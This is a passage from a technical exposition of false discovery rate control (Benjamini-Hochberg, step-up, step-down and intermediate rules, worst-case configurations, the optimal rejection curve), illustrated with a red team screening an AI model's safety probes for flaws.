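For BH, c_k = αk/m, so c(R_i)/R_i equals α/m for every value of R_i. The identity then sums m0 terms, each equal to α/m, which gives the known value απ0. The flaws enter the formula only through R_i, which cancels, so the result holds even if the flaws are copies of one another.

If the null p-values are conservative, the identity gives an upper bound instead of an exact value. Benjamini and Yekutieli point out that the original 1995 proof needed uniform p-values and so did not cover discrete tests. Their version covers discrete tests and one-sided nulls such as "the failure rate is at most 1%".

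The average FDP of BH, which is its FDR, does not depend on how easy the flaws are to detect, but the variation in FDP from one screen to the next does. Roquain and Villers give formulas for this variation in *Exact calculations for false discovery proportion with application to least favorable configurations*. For 2,000 probes, 5% of them real flaws, and α = 0.05, the formulas give a standard deviation of about 0.02 if the flaws are obvious and about 0.21 if they are undetectable, although the FDR is 0.0475 in both cases. With obvious flaws, almost every list contains close to 5% false alarms. With undetectable ones, about one screen in twenty produces a list, and nearly everything on it is a false alarm.

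Flaws of moderate strength fall in between. One of their examples has 1,000 hypotheses, of which about 32 are real effects that shift a normal test statistic by three standard deviations. BH at 0.05 keeps the FDR below 0.05, but the FDP exceeds 0.1 in about 17% of screens. So even under BH, how far a team can trust a single list depends on the strength of the flaws.

### The ratio c_k/k

With other critical values, R_i no longer cancels. Two hypotheses are enough to show what happens. Let the first be a true null and the second a real flaw with p-value p_2. If p_1 were zero, the rule would reject both hypotheses when p_2 ≤ c_2 and only the first otherwise. So R_1 is 2 with probability q, the probability that p_2 ≤ c_2, and the identity gives

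FDR = (1 − q) × c_1 + q × c_2/2.

If the flaw is undetectable, q = 0 and the FDR is c_1, because only the true null can be rejected and any list that contains it is entirely false. If the flaw is obvious, q = 1 and the FDR is c_2/2. The flaw is then always on the list, so the null only has to pass the looser cutoff c_2, but when it does, it makes up only half of the list.

| Critical values | FDR, undetectable flaw | FDR, obvious flaw |
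|---|---|---|
| BH at 0.1: 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Same cutoff twice: 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Raised second value: 0.05 and 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Which case is worse depends on whether c_2/2 is larger or smaller than c_1. With more hypotheses, the same comparison extends to all the ratios c_k/k. The earlier rough estimate of the FDP, mt/R for R flags at cutoff t, becomes m × c_k/k for k flags at cutoff c_k. The ratio c_k/k therefore determines the estimated share of false alarms the rule allows in a list of length k, which for BH is α at every length.

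Lowering a flaw's p-value never shortens the list, so it never lowers R_i. If c_k/k never falls as k grows, a larger R_i cannot lower the ratio, so making a flaw stronger cannot lower the FDR. The worst case for a given m0 is then the Dirac-uniform configuration, in which every flaw has a p-value of zero. If c_k/k never rises, stronger flaws cannot raise the FDR, and the worst case is undetectable flaws. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved both statements for independent p-values. *On the consistency of adaptive multiple tests* (2018) gives a sharper form of the first: when the ratio never falls, the FDR never increases as the p-value of any single flaw rises. A team can therefore compare two models that differ in one flaw without assuming anything about how the strengths of the other flaws are distributed.

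A flaw can be "undetectable" in two senses. In the extreme sense, its p-value is so high that the rule never flags it. This can happen with a badly designed probe, such as one whose judge misses every real failure. In the milder sense, its p-value is uniformly distributed, as if it were a true null, which is the worst case if the tests are no worse than guessing.

Both statements hold the number of true nulls, m0, fixed, so the team still has to find the worst m0. When the ratio never rises, the overall worst case is a model without flaws. If the rule never flags the flaws, every flag is false, so the FDR equals the probability of raising any flag, which grows with m0. When the ratio never falls, the team has to calculate the FDR with obvious flaws for each m0 from 1 to m and take the largest value.

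*On the false discovery rate and an asymptotically optimal rejection curve* calls the Dirac-uniform configuration an unrealistic worst case. That is fair for genetics, where most effects are modest, but safety probes can come close to this configuration. In the earlier screen with 50 answers per probe, six failures were enough to flag a probe even if no other probe stood out. A model with a 30% failure rate on a probe reaches six failures over 99.9% of the time. Flaws this large are not unusual for a red team, so a rule that does badly when there are many of them is a practical problem.

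### A fixed cutoff and a doubled one

Suppose again that a team runs 2,000 probes, and that it flags every p-value at or below 0.001. This is a step-up rule whose critical values are all 0.001, so c_k/k falls as k increases. The worst case is therefore a model without flaws. Its 2,000 harmless probes produce two false alarms on average, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 0.86, which is also the FDR.

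If the model has 100 obvious flaws, the same cutoff gives about 1.9 false alarms on a list of about 102, so the FDR is about 0.02. The expected number of false alarms per harmless probe has not changed. The FDR falls below 0.05 only if the model has at least 37 obvious flaws. Ferreira and Zwinderman call the use of one uncorrected cutoff for all hypotheses "uncritical testing". A single cutoff can keep the FDR at 0.05 for a flawless model only if it is very strict, at about 0.0000256, which is almost exactly the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.000025.

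A second team starts from BH at α = 0.05. It reasons that a model with more than 50 flags is plainly flawed, and it would accept a few more errors there to get a longer list. It therefore keeps the critical values at 0.000025k up to rank 50 and doubles them to 0.00005k from rank 51 on. The ratio c_k/k rises from 0.000025 to 0.00005 at rank 51 and never falls, so obvious flaws are the worst case.

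On a flawless model, the doubled values practically never matter. They apply only if at least 51 p-values are at or below 0.00255, and only about five are expected. The FDR is therefore 0.05, as under BH. With 100 obvious flaws, R_i is always at least 101, so the ratio is always 0.00005, and the identity gives 1,900 × 0.00005 = 0.095. BH already finds every flaw, so the doubled values add only false alarms. The average list grows from about 105 flags, five of them false, to about 110.5 flags, 10.5 of them false.

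The table below adds a model with 100 weaker flaws, each of which a single test at 0.05 would catch 80% of the time.

| Rule | No flaws | 100 weaker flaws | 100 obvious flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| BH at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Fixed cutoff 0.001 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| BH at 0.05, doubled beyond rank 50 | 0.05 | 0.052 | 0.095 |

A natural way to check a home-made rule is to run it many times on a clean reference model, or on data with shuffled labels, which simulate one. This would immediately show that the fixed cutoff fails, but it would miss the problem with the doubled rule, whose FDR on a clean model is indistinguishable from 0.05. Adding weaker flaws to the reference model hardly helps, because the list then seldom gets past rank 50. The failure appears only when the model has enough strong flaws to fill the first 50 ranks. The doubled rule's FDR is highest when there are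 exactly 50 obvious flaws, where it equals 1,950 × 0.00005 = 0.0975.

The second team could have foreseen the problem with a simple bound. Heesen and Janssen (2014), in *Inequalities for the false discovery rate (FDR) under dependence*, show that the FDR of any step-up rule lies between π0 times the smallest value of m × c_k/k and π0 times the largest. This follows from the identity, because the average of c(R_i)/R_i cannot lie outside the range of c_k/k. For the doubled rule, the range is 0.05π0 to 0.1π0, and the FDR reaches the upper end when there are 100 obvious flaws. When the tests are dependent, the lower end can fail, and the upper end holds only under further conditions. For the fixed cutoff, the largest value of m × c_k/k is 2, so the bound is uninformative.

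### How much the later cutoffs can rise

Could the second team have raised its later cutoffs by a smaller amount? The identity also limits what is possible. Suppose that c_k/k never falls, and take a model with k − 1 obvious flaws and m − k + 1 true nulls. Then R_i is at least k for every true null, so the FDR is at least (m − k + 1) × c_k/k. A rule that keeps the FDR at or below α must therefore have

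c_k ≤ αk/(m − k + 1).

At rank 51 of 2,000, with α = 0.05, this ceiling is about 0.0013, and the doubled rule's cutoff is 0.00255. The ceiling does not reach twice the BH value until rank 1,001, so a rule with a non-falling ratio cannot double BH's cutoffs until the list covers half the probes.

A rule must stay below the ceiling to control the FDR at α, but that is not sufficient. Heesen and Janssen prove that if the ratio never falls and c_1 equals α/m, then BH is the only rule that controls the FDR at α. On a flawless model, the FDR is m times the average of c(R_i)/R_i. If the first ratio is already α/m and a later one is higher, the average is above α/m, so the FDR is above α. The doubled rule exceeds α on a flawless model in this way, though by too little to measure. A team that wants higher cutoffs for long lists must therefore set lower cutoffs for short ones.

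With two hypotheses and α = 0.1, BH uses cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.10, and the ceiling for the second cutoff is 0.2. If the team uses 0.2, and one behaviour has an obvious flaw while the other is a true null, the FDR is 0.2/2 = 0.1, which is just allowed. With two true nulls, the FDR is the probability of any rejection. Both p-values are at or below 0.2 with probability 0.04, and the rule then rejects both. Otherwise it rejects only if one p-value is at or below the first cutoff, c_1, and the other is above 0.2, which has probability 2 × c_1 × 0.8. The total is 0.1 if c_1 = 0.0375, so the team can double BH's second cutoff if it lowers the first by a quarter.

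### Ratios that rise and then fall

Neither of the two worst cases applies to a rule whose ratio c_k/k rises at some ranks and falls at others. Suppose that the second team, to limit the length of its lists, adds a cap to the doubled rule so that it never flags a p-value above 0.005. The ratio jumps up at rank 51, stays level until the cap takes effect at rank 100, and falls after that.

Suppose the model has 300 flaws. If all of them are obvious, R_i is over 300, the cap applies, and the FDR is about 0.027. If all are undetectable, the list almost never extends past rank 50, and the FDR is about 0.0425. But if 60 are obvious and 240 are undetectable, the list has about 66 entries, the length at which the ratio is highest, and the FDR is 1,700 × 0.00005 = 0.085. A team that tested only the two extremes would wrongly conclude that its rule keeps the FDR below 0.05.

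The cap lowers the FDR for some models and never makes the list longer, but it removes the property that made the worst case easy to find. For rules without this property, Finner, Dickhaus and Roters give an upper bound on the FDR. They replace each c_k/k with the largest ratio at any rank up to k, so that the ratios never fall as k grows, and then average the new ratio under the Dirac-uniform configuration. In the example, the new ratio is 0.00005 at every rank above 50, so with 300 flaws the bound is 0.085, and the mixed model's FDR reaches it. In general, the bound can be higher than the worst-case FDR.

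A team that assumes a distribution for the p-values of the flaws can compute the FDR exactly. Roquain and Villers let each hypothesis be a true null with probability π0, independently of the others, and let G(t) be the probability that a p-value is at or below t. They show that if a step-up rule makes k rejections, the number of false ones has a binomial distribution in which each rejection is false with probability π0 × c_k/G(c_k). Combined with the distribution of the number of rejections, this gives the FDR, the power and the full distribution of the FDP. They say the formulas can be computed for up to about 1,000 hypotheses. For larger screens, simulation is the practical alternative.

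### The asymptotically optimal rejection curve

When half of the hypotheses are real effects, BH at 0.05 has an FDR of only 0.025. In *On the false discovery rate and an asymptotically optimal rejection curve*, Finner, Dickhaus and Roters asked which single set of fixed critical values would bring the FDR up to the full allowed level for every π0.

They work with the Dirac-uniform configuration and let m grow without limit. If the team flags everything at or below a cutoff t, it flags all the flaws, which are a share 1 − π0 of the hypotheses, and a share π0 × t that are false alarms. The FDR is then

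π0t / (1 − π0 + π0t).

Setting this equal to α gives the cutoff t = α(1 − π0)/(π0(1 − α)). The team doesn't know π0, but it can see the share of hypotheses it has flagged. At this cutoff, that share is (1 − π0)/(1 − α), because a proportion 1 − α of the flags are real. Solving for π0 in terms of k/m, and putting the result into the formula for t, gives the critical values

c_k = αk/(m − k(1 − α)).

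These are the BH values with m replaced by m − k(1 − α). If a list of k flags has an FDP of α, it contains k(1 − α) real flaws, so at most m − k(1 − α) hypotheses can be true nulls. The formula thus contains a running estimate of m0 that gets smaller as the list gets longer. The function behind these critical values is the asymptotically optimal rejection curve. For m = 2,000 and α = 0.05, it compares with BH as follows:

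| Rank k | BH | Optimal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000025 | 0.000025 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 0.0164 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| 1,900 | 0.0475 | 0.49 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 1 |

A plain step-up rule fails because the cutoff in the last row is 1. Every p-value is at most 1, so the largest one always passes at rank 2,000, and the rule rejects all 2,000 hypotheses whatever the data. Its FDR is π0, which is 0.95 for a model with 100 flaws and 1 for a model with none. The algebra that gives a cutoff of 1 is correct. If a list of all m hypotheses has an FDP of α, then αm of them are true nulls and all of those are on the list, which only a cutoff of 1 can guarantee. But the derivation assumed a cutoff chosen to suit π0, whereas the step-up rule uses the largest rank that passes, which is always 2,000.

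The repair has to change the end of the curve or the way the rule searches it. One option is to follow the curve up to some rank i and then set c_k = (k/i) × c_i, which keeps the ratio c_k/k level from there on. Because the ratio never falls, the Dirac-uniform configuration is still the worst case and the team can calculate the largest FDR. Another option is to cap the critical values at some number below 1. The ratio then falls beyond the cap, and the authors warn that the calculation becomes "much subtler". A third option keeps the curve but starts the search at a middle rank instead of the last one. This makes it a step-up-down rule, and Blanchard and colleagues found that obvious flaws need not be the worst case for such rules.

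Finner, Dickhaus and Roters prove that all of these versions keep the FDR at or below α in the limit of infinitely many independent tests. They also prove that the curve is asymptotically optimal. If a fixed step-up rule had a higher cutoff than the curve at some share of rejections, then for some π0 the list under the Dirac-uniform configuration would end at that share, and the FDR would exceed α.

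Heesen and Janssen extend the calculation to other rules. Suppose that a rule accepts the cutoff t only if at least a share f(t) of the p-values lie at or below it. For a continuous f that stays clear of a cutoff of 1, the largest FDR in the limit is the maximum over t of

t(1 − f(t)) / ((1 − t)f(t)).

This expression equals α at every t for the optimal curve. Its maximum for the doubled rule, with the change at 2.5% of the hypotheses, is about 0.098, close to the 0.0975 found above for 2,000 probes.

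### Exact control with a finite number of tests

For finite m, the FDR of the repaired rules can exceed α, because c_1 is slightly above α/m. Finner, Dickhaus and Roters calculated the excess for the version with a level ratio at the end and a largest critical value of 0.5. With 100 hypotheses and α = 0.05, the FDR is above 0.05 when 12 to 35 of the nulls are true, and it peaks at 0.058 with 16 true nulls. With 500 or 1,000 hypotheses the excess is small. Finner and colleagues consider the curve safe to use from about 500 hypotheses, because flaws of realistic strength give a much lower FDR than obvious ones. That judgement is about typical data, so a team that needs a guarantee cannot rely on it.

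Strict control is possible with a small constant β in the denominator:

c_k = αk/(m + β − k(1 − α)).

For m = 100 and α = 0.05, β = 1.76 is enough for a step-up rule. The first critical value is then 0.000496, less than 1% below BH's 0.0005, and the fiftieth is 0.046, nearly double BH's 0.025. As with two hypotheses, a lower first critical value allows a higher later one, but here the trade is much more favourable.

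A smaller constant, β = 1, is sufficient for a step-down rule, which makes fewer rejections with the same critical values. It is easy to use this constant in a step-up rule by mistake. Heesen and Janssen calculated the effect for 300 hypotheses at α = 0.05 and found that the FDR was largest, at 0.0617, with 32 true nulls and 268 obvious flaws. Most of the excess over α comes from the last few critical values. When they held the ratio c_k/k constant from rank 283 on, which lowers the largest critical value from 0.94 to 0.47, the worst FDR fell to 0.0510. Holding it constant from rank 223 on lowered the worst FDR to 0.0501.

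Instead of increasing β, a team can keep it at 1 and replace the factor 1 − α in the denominator with a smaller number a. Heesen and Janssen show that exactly one value of a makes the largest FDR equal to α. For ten hypotheses and α = 0.05, it is about 0.92, compared with 0.95 for the original curve. With critical values of this form, the FDR is (αm0 + a × E[V])/(m + β). For a given m0, the only unknown is E[V], the expected number of false alarms, which is largest when all the flaws are obvious.

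How much a team gains by using the optimal curve instead of BH depends on the share of real flaws. With 100 obvious flaws among 2,000 probes, the list has about 105 entries, and the curve's cutoff there is 0.00276, compared with 0.00263 under BH, a 5% increase that will rarely change the list. In a second-stage screen of 150 preselected probes, half of them real flaws, the cutoff at the end of the list is 0.053 instead of 0.026. But the curve can fail to control the FDR when test statistics are positively correlated, even where BH keeps its bound.

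## Step-down and intermediate rules

Under a step-up rule, a flag can depend on weaker results further down the list. A team may prefer a step-down rule, which avoids this by stopping at the first failure. Sometimes a step-down rule is the only option, because a step-up rule has to start from the largest p-value. If a team predicts refusals by adding autoencoder features to a regression one at a time, it gets a p-value for each feature only when that feature enters, so it can't know the largest one at the start. Gavrilov, Benjamini and Sarkar (2009), in *An adaptive step-down procedure with proven FDR control under independence*, recommend their step-down rule for this kind of model building.

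A step-up-down rule begins at a rank the team fixes in advance. If the p-value at that rank passes, the search moves to larger p-values until one fails. If that p-value fails, the search moves to smaller p-values until one passes. Starting at rank 1 gives the step-down rule, and starting at rank m gives the step-up rule. Starting in the middle prevents an unlucky failure among the first few ranks from ending the search. With the asymptotically optimal rejection curve, it also keeps the search from beginning at the last cutoffs, which are close to 1.

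Here are ten invented p-values with the BH critical values for α = 0.1:

| Rank k | p-value | c_k | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | no |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | yes |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.05 | yes |
| 6 | 0.064 | 0.06 | no |
| 7 | 0.069 | 0.07 | yes |
| 8 | 0.450 | 0.08 | no |
| 9 | 0.680 | 0.09 | no |
| 10 | 0.910 | 0.10 | no |

The step-down rule stops at rank 3 and rejects two hypotheses, while the step-up rule rejects seven. A search that starts at rank 4 passes ranks 4 and 5, fails at rank 6 and rejects five hypotheses, including the third, whose p-value is above its cutoff. Starting at rank 5 or 6 also gives five rejections.

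### Where the leave-one-out argument fails

A step-up rule rejects a true null i exactly when p_i ≤ c(R_i), where R_i is the number of rejections it would make if p_i were zero. This equivalence need not hold for a step-down rule, as the third hypothesis in the table shows. If its p-value were zero, the sorted list would begin 0, 0.002, 0.009, 0.038, 0.047, 0.064. The first five ranks would pass and the sixth would fail, so R_i is 5 and c(R_i) is 0.05. The actual p-value of 0.034 is below 0.05, but the step-down rule does not reject the hypothesis.

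The argument for step-up rules relied on rank R_i passing with the real p-value as well. Rank 5 passes here, but a step-down rule also requires every earlier rank to pass, and rank 3 fails with the real p-value.

To find the right cutoff, set p_i to one instead of zero. The step-down rule would then reject two hypotheses, so the null has to pass at rank 3, where the cutoff is 0.03. In general, let S_i be one more than the number of rejections the rule would make if p_i were one. The rule rejects null i exactly when p_i ≤ c(S_i), and it then makes R_i rejections in total. For independent tests with uniform null p-values, this gives

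FDR = Σ E[c(S_i)/R_i], where the sum runs over the true nulls i.

S_i can be smaller than R_i but never larger, because after a null passes at rank 3, the procedure may go on to reject at ranks 4 and 5. With BH critical values, each true null now contributes α/m times the average of S_i/R_i, which depends on the flaws.

The earlier example with one true null, one real flaw and cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.10 shows the effect. If the flaw's p-value is zero or above 0.10, the step-down rule has an FDR of 0.05, like the step-up rule. But if the flaw's p-value is 0.07, the step-down rule lists the null only when the null's p-value is at most 0.05, and it then lists the flaw too. Its FDR is therefore only 0.025, while the step-up rule's is still 0.05.

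### A sufficient condition for step-down rules

Since S_i and R_i can both change when a flaw becomes stronger, a non-falling ratio c_k/k no longer settles the worst case. Roquain and Villers give a different condition in *Exact calculations for false discovery proportion with application to least favorable configurations*. For each rank k, draw m − k independent p-values uniformly between c_k and 1, and continue the step-down search through them from rank k + 1. Let I_k be the number of further rejections. The condition is that

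a_k = c_k × E[1/(k + I_k)]

never falls as k grows. The number a_k is the average contribution to the FDP of a true null whose cutoff is c_k, if all the hypotheses still unrejected are true nulls too.

Under this condition, the Dirac-uniform configuration has the largest FDR. The theorem assumes that each hypothesis is a true null with probability π0, independently of the others, and that the p-values of the flaws have a concave distribution function. Concavity means that the density of these p-values never rises as p increases, so the theorem does not cover a flaw whose p-value is always 0.07.

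Concavity ensures that real flaws among the remaining hypotheses lengthen the list at least as much as true nulls would. A null with cutoff c_k therefore contributes at most a_k on average. Stronger flaws make S_i larger, which cannot lower the bound if a_k never decreases as k grows. When the flaws are obvious, S_i is as large as possible and only true nulls remain after them, so the FDR equals the bound.

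Roquain and Villers prove that the BH critical values meet the condition. For other cutoffs, a team can check it numerically, since it involves only m numbers. The worst case can differ from that of the step-up rule with the same cutoffs, so a team that switches between the two rules may have to look for it again. For example, with 50 hypotheses and c_k = 0.9 × (k/50)^0.9, the ratio c_k/k falls as k grows, but a_k does not. Among concave distributions, the worst case is therefore undetectable flaws for the step-up rule and obvious flaws for the step-down rule.

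### The Gavrilov-Benjamini-Sarkar rule

With BH critical values, a step-down rule rejects no more than BH and often less. It becomes attractive when it permits higher cutoffs. The rule of Gavrilov and colleagues is a step-down rule with

c_k = αk/(m + 1 − k(1 − α)).

These are the values of the optimal curve with one added to the denominator. In the example with ten p-values, the first eight are 0.0099, 0.0217, 0.0361, 0.0541, 0.0769, 0.107, 0.149 and 0.211. The first seven ranks now pass, so the rule rejects seven hypotheses, as many as BH.

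Finner, Dickhaus and Roters had thought that a proof of FDR control for a finite number of tests would be very difficult. Gavrilov and colleagues found one that takes about a page. It covers every step-down rule with

c_k/(1 − c_k) ≤ αk/(m + 1 − k),

and their own cutoffs meet this with equality. It requires independent tests with uniform null p-values. In the notation used above, the argument runs as follows:

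1. Since R_i is at least S_i, null i contributes at most c(S_i)/S_i to the FDR on average.
2. By the condition on the cutoffs, this is at most α(1 − c(S_i))/(m + 1 − S_i).
3. The factor 1 − c(S_i) is the probability, given the other p-values, that the rule does not reject null i. In that case it makes S_i − 1 rejections and leaves m + 1 − S_i hypotheses unrejected.
4. Summing over the true nulls shows that the FDR is at most α times the expected share of true nulls among the unrejected hypotheses.

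This share cannot exceed 1, so the FDR is at most α however strong the flaws are. The proof does not require identifying the worst case. To locate the worst case, Roquain and Villers checked their condition for these cutoffs at six levels α and four values of m up to 100. It held every time, but they have no general proof.

Step 3 fails for a step-up rule because, when the rule does not reject a null, R_i does not determine how many hypotheses it rejects. Gavrilov and colleagues argue that the step-up rule with their cutoffs would reject almost everything in a large screen, because the last cutoff approaches 1. The failure is usually much milder, as in Heesen and Janssen's example with 300 hypotheses. With 2,000 probes and α = 0.05, the last cutoff is 0.990, and at least one of 1,900 harmless probes practically always has a larger p-value.

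Gavrilov and colleagues compared the power of their rule and BH in simulations at α = 0.05. The real effects shifted a normal test statistic by one, two, three or four standard deviations, in equal proportions. With 4,096 tests, half of them true nulls, BH found 87% as many real effects as a version of BH given the number of true nulls, and their rule found 94% as many. When three quarters of the tests were true nulls, the figures were 94% and 97%. A red team that expects few flaws therefore gains little from using their rule instead of BH, as with the optimal curve.

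Ghosh (2026), in *Sharp Asymptotic Minimaxity of the Gavrilov–Benjamini–Sarkar Step-Down Testing Procedure*, shows that this step-down rule attains the smallest possible worst-case error in the limit of large, sparse screens, even though one early failure blocks all later rejections. The result covers n independent normal test statistics, of which s have a real effect, each of at least √(2 log(n/s)) + b standard deviations. The error is the number of false alarms plus missed effects, divided by s. In the limit, no rule can keep the worst case of this error below 1 − Φ(b), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and the step-down rule reaches that bound. For 100 flaws among 2,000 probes and b = 1, each flaw must be at least 3.45 standard deviations, and the bound is about 16%. The theorem assumes that the number of flaws grows, their share shrinks to zero and α tends slowly to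 zero, so it is only a rough guide for a screen of this size at a fixed level.

The proof of FDR control requires independence. In simulations with 512 equally correlated test statistics (correlation 0.8), Gavrilov and colleagues found an FDR of up to 0.061 at a target of 0.05. They also prove that a larger constant in the denominator, m(1 − α) instead of 1, restores control under a form of positive dependence. However, none of the resulting cutoffs exceeds the BH cutoff at the same rank, and BH's FDR bound also holds under that dependence. BH is therefore the better choice for a team whose tests are dependent in this way.

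### The conjecture about intermediate rules

Blanchard and colleagues found that obvious flaws (the Dirac-uniform configuration) are not always the worst case for rules that start at a middle rank, even with BH critical values and flaws whose p-values have a concave distribution function. Earlier results had led them to consider the conjecture that, under these conditions, this configuration is the worst case for every starting rank and every number of tests. It is a worst case under the same conditions when the rule starts at the lowest or highest rank. For starting ranks in between, Gontscharuk had shown in 2010 that it is the worst case in the limit of many tests, for cutoffs whose ratio c_k/k never falls and under some regularity conditions.

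They calculated the FDR exactly instead of simulating it because the difference they were looking for was small. A step-up-down rule behaves like a step-up rule if the p-value at its starting rank fails and like a step-down rule if it passes, so they calculated the two cases separately and added the results. Each case needed the probability of exactly k rejections with j true nulls among them. For the step-down case, this requires the probability that k p-values, j of them uniform and the rest with distribution function F, all pass when sorted.

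Steck's recursion, a standard formula, gives this probability when all the p-values have the same distribution. Blanchard and colleagues extended it to two groups. Write Ψ(k, j) for the probability that all k sorted values pass the cutoffs t_1 ≤ ... ≤ t_k. Then

Ψ(k, j) = t_k^j × F(t_k)^(k − j) − Σ C(j, b) × C(k − j, a − b) × (t_k − t_(a+1))^(j − b) × (F(t_k) − F(t_(a+1)))^(k − j − a + b) × Ψ(a, b).

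The first term is the probability that all k values are at or below the last cutoff. The sum removes the cases in which an earlier rank fails. If the first failure is at rank a + 1, then a values have passed, b of them from true nulls, and all the others lie between t_(a+1) and t_k. The sum runs over a from 0 to k − 2 and all possible b. The method's running time grows polynomially with k, compared with exponentially for earlier methods, and it is practical for several hundred tests.

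### The counterexample

The counterexample has ten independent tests, seven of them true nulls, with α = 0.5 and BH critical values, so that c_k = 0.05k. The three flaws are either obvious, with p-values of zero, or undetectable, with p-values as uniform as those of the true nulls. Blanchard and colleagues report that undetectable flaws give the larger FDR for starting ranks 4 to 7. Their formulas give these values:

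| Starting rank | FDR, obvious flaws | FDR, undetectable flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (step-down) | 0.330 | 0.281 |
| 4 | 0.330 | 0.343 |
| 5 | 0.336 | 0.347 |
| 6 | 0.342 | 0.349 |
| 7 | 0.347 | 0.349 |
| 10 (step-up) | 0.350 | 0.350 |

The reversal comes from where the true nulls fall relative to the starting rank. With undetectable flaws, all ten p-values look alike and 70% of any flags are false on average, so the FDR is 0.7 times the probability of flagging anything. BH flags something half the time. A search from rank 4 misses only cases where ranks 1 to 4 all fail and a later rank passes, so it still flags something 49% of the time.

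When the flaws are obvious, the first three ranks always pass. A search from rank 4 then starts at the smallest p-value of a true null and stops at the first failure. This makes it a pure step-down search, which eliminates more false alarms than the search among ten uniform p-values does. The FDR drops from 0.350 to 0.330.

At rank 4 the difference is 0.013, or about 4% of the FDR. Very weak flaws, not only completely undetectable ones, give a larger FDR than obvious ones, because the FDR changes continuously with the strength of the flaws. Blanchard and colleagues found the same with a shift of one standard deviation and a start at rank 5, and confirmed the results with separate simulations. A level of 0.5 is far higher than any team would choose. Blanchard and colleagues note that the effect persists at lower levels but is smaller. It also shrinks as the number of tests grows.

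They also bound how far any configuration's FDR can exceed that of the Dirac-uniform configuration. For BH critical values and the optimal curve, the excess is at most of order √(log m / m)/(1 − π0), provided that π0 stays above α and, for the curve, that the search does not start too close to the last rank. For 2,000 tests with BH critical values at α = 0.05, the explicit bound is about 0.005 if half of the hypotheses are real flaws. If only 5% are, it is about 0.05, as large as the whole permitted FDR. The bound is therefore useless for a typical safety screen, although the true excess may be far smaller.

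The counterexample matters most to a team that tunes its cutoffs. Such teams commonly add a constant β to the denominator of the optimal curve's cutoffs and look for the smallest β that keeps the FDR at or below α when flaws are obvious. This method is rigorous for a step-up rule. But Blanchard and colleagues found that their counterexample extends to these cutoffs, so for an intermediate rule the same search could return a β at which weaker flaws push the FDR above α.

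### The bound that carries over

No value in the table exceeds 0.350, the FDR of BH. This follows from a general theorem in *False Discovery Rate Control of Step-Up-Down Tests* (Finner, Gontscharuk and Dickhaus, 2012). If c_k/k never falls as k increases, and the tests are independent with uniform null p-values, then a step-up-down rule with any starting rank has at most the FDR of the step-up rule with the same cutoffs, in every configuration. It therefore controls the FDR at α whenever the step-up rule does.

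The proof uses one direction of the leave-one-out argument. If a step-up-down rule rejects null i, then p_i ≤ c(R_i) and the rule makes R_i rejections. The converse can fail, so the sum of the averages of c(R_i)/R_i is only an upper bound on the FDR. A step-up rule with the same cutoffs never makes fewer rejections, so its R_i is at least as large. Since c_k/k never decreases as k grows, the step-up rule's sum is also at least as large, and that sum equals the step-up rule's FDR.

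Without the condition on c_k/k, a step-down rule can have a higher FDR than the step-up rule with the same cutoffs. Suppose there are one true null and two flaws whose p-values are always 0.07, and the cutoffs are 0.05, 0.06 and 0.08. The step-up rule rejects all three hypotheses if the null's p-value is at or below 0.08 and otherwise rejects nothing, so its FDR is 0.08/3, or about 0.027. The step-down rule rejects only the null, whenever its p-value is at or below 0.05, so its FDR is 0.05. The step-down rule makes fewer false rejections, but its FDR is higher because it never rejects the two flaws, so any false rejection is its only rejection.

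The Dirac-uniform configuration still gives a safe bound. Finner and colleagues show that, when c_k/k never decreases as k grows, the FDR of a step-up-down rule with m0 true nulls is at most m0 times the average of c(R)/R. Here R is the number of rejections when m0 − 1 p-values are uniform and the rest are zero. A team can calculate this bound for each m0 and choose β so that the largest value is at most α. The bound holds for flaws of any strength, so this avoids the error of tuning β on the FDR when flaws are obvious.

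Starting at a later rank never rejects fewer hypotheses if the cutoffs stay the same, but it may require a larger β, which lowers the cutoffs. For a step-up rule, the β needed by this calculation grows without limit as m increases, though more slowly than m. For 2,000 tests at α = 0.05, Finner and colleagues found that β = 1.58 is enough for a step-down rule and for any search that starts at or before rank 1,436. A red team with 2,000 probes could start at rank 200, well beyond the number of flaws it expects, and use the same cutoffs as if it had started at rank 1. A few p-values above their cutoffs at the first ranks would not end its search, and the FDR would stay at or below 0.05 as long as the tests were independent.

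## Cutoffs estimated from the data and results filtered afterwards

When a team improvises a rule, it may estimate its cutoffs from the p-values instead of searching through a fixed list, or it may filter its flags afterwards by removing duplicates or publishing only those it considers important. Blanchard and Roquain (2008), in *Two simple sufficient conditions for FDR control*, give two conditions that a team can check for such a rule instead of looking for a new proof. First, the rule must be self-consistent, which means that every hypothesis it rejects has a p-value of at most αR/m, where R is the number of hypotheses it finally rejects. Second, R must never rise when a p-value rises. If the p-value of each true null is independent of all the others, a rule that meets both conditions has an FDR of at most π0α, for flaws of any strength.

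The proof takes one true null i at a time and holds all the other p-values fixed:

1. R then depends only on p_i, and it never rises as p_i rises.
2. The rule can reject null i only where p_i ≤ αR/m. Let u be the upper end of the range of p_i in which this inequality holds.
3. Near u, the inequality forces R to be at least mu/α. For smaller p_i, R is no smaller. So whenever the rule rejects null i, that null adds at most α/(mu) to the FDP.
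4. A valid p_i falls at or below u with probability at most u, so null i adds at most u × α/(mu) = α/m on average.
5. The m0 true nulls together add at most m0 × α/m = π0α.

BH meets both conditions, as do step-down and intermediate rules with BH cutoffs. The BH list contains every other self-consistent list for the same p-values. The conditions are most useful when a list has to satisfy some further requirement. Blanchard and Roquain mention medical images, where a user may want the flagged pixels to form only a few connected regions. A red team could likewise flag a behaviour only together with at least two paraphrases of it. The longest self-consistent list that meets this requirement never gets longer when a p-value rises, so the bound π0α applies to it.

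### Self-consistency alone

Dwork, Su and Zhang studied rules that satisfy only the first condition in *Private False Discovery Rate Control* (2015). They added random noise to the p-values to hide each person's data, and the noise can make a rule reject one hypothesis but not another with a smaller p-value. Their *Differentially Private False Discovery Rate Control* (2018) calls self-consistent rules "compliant".

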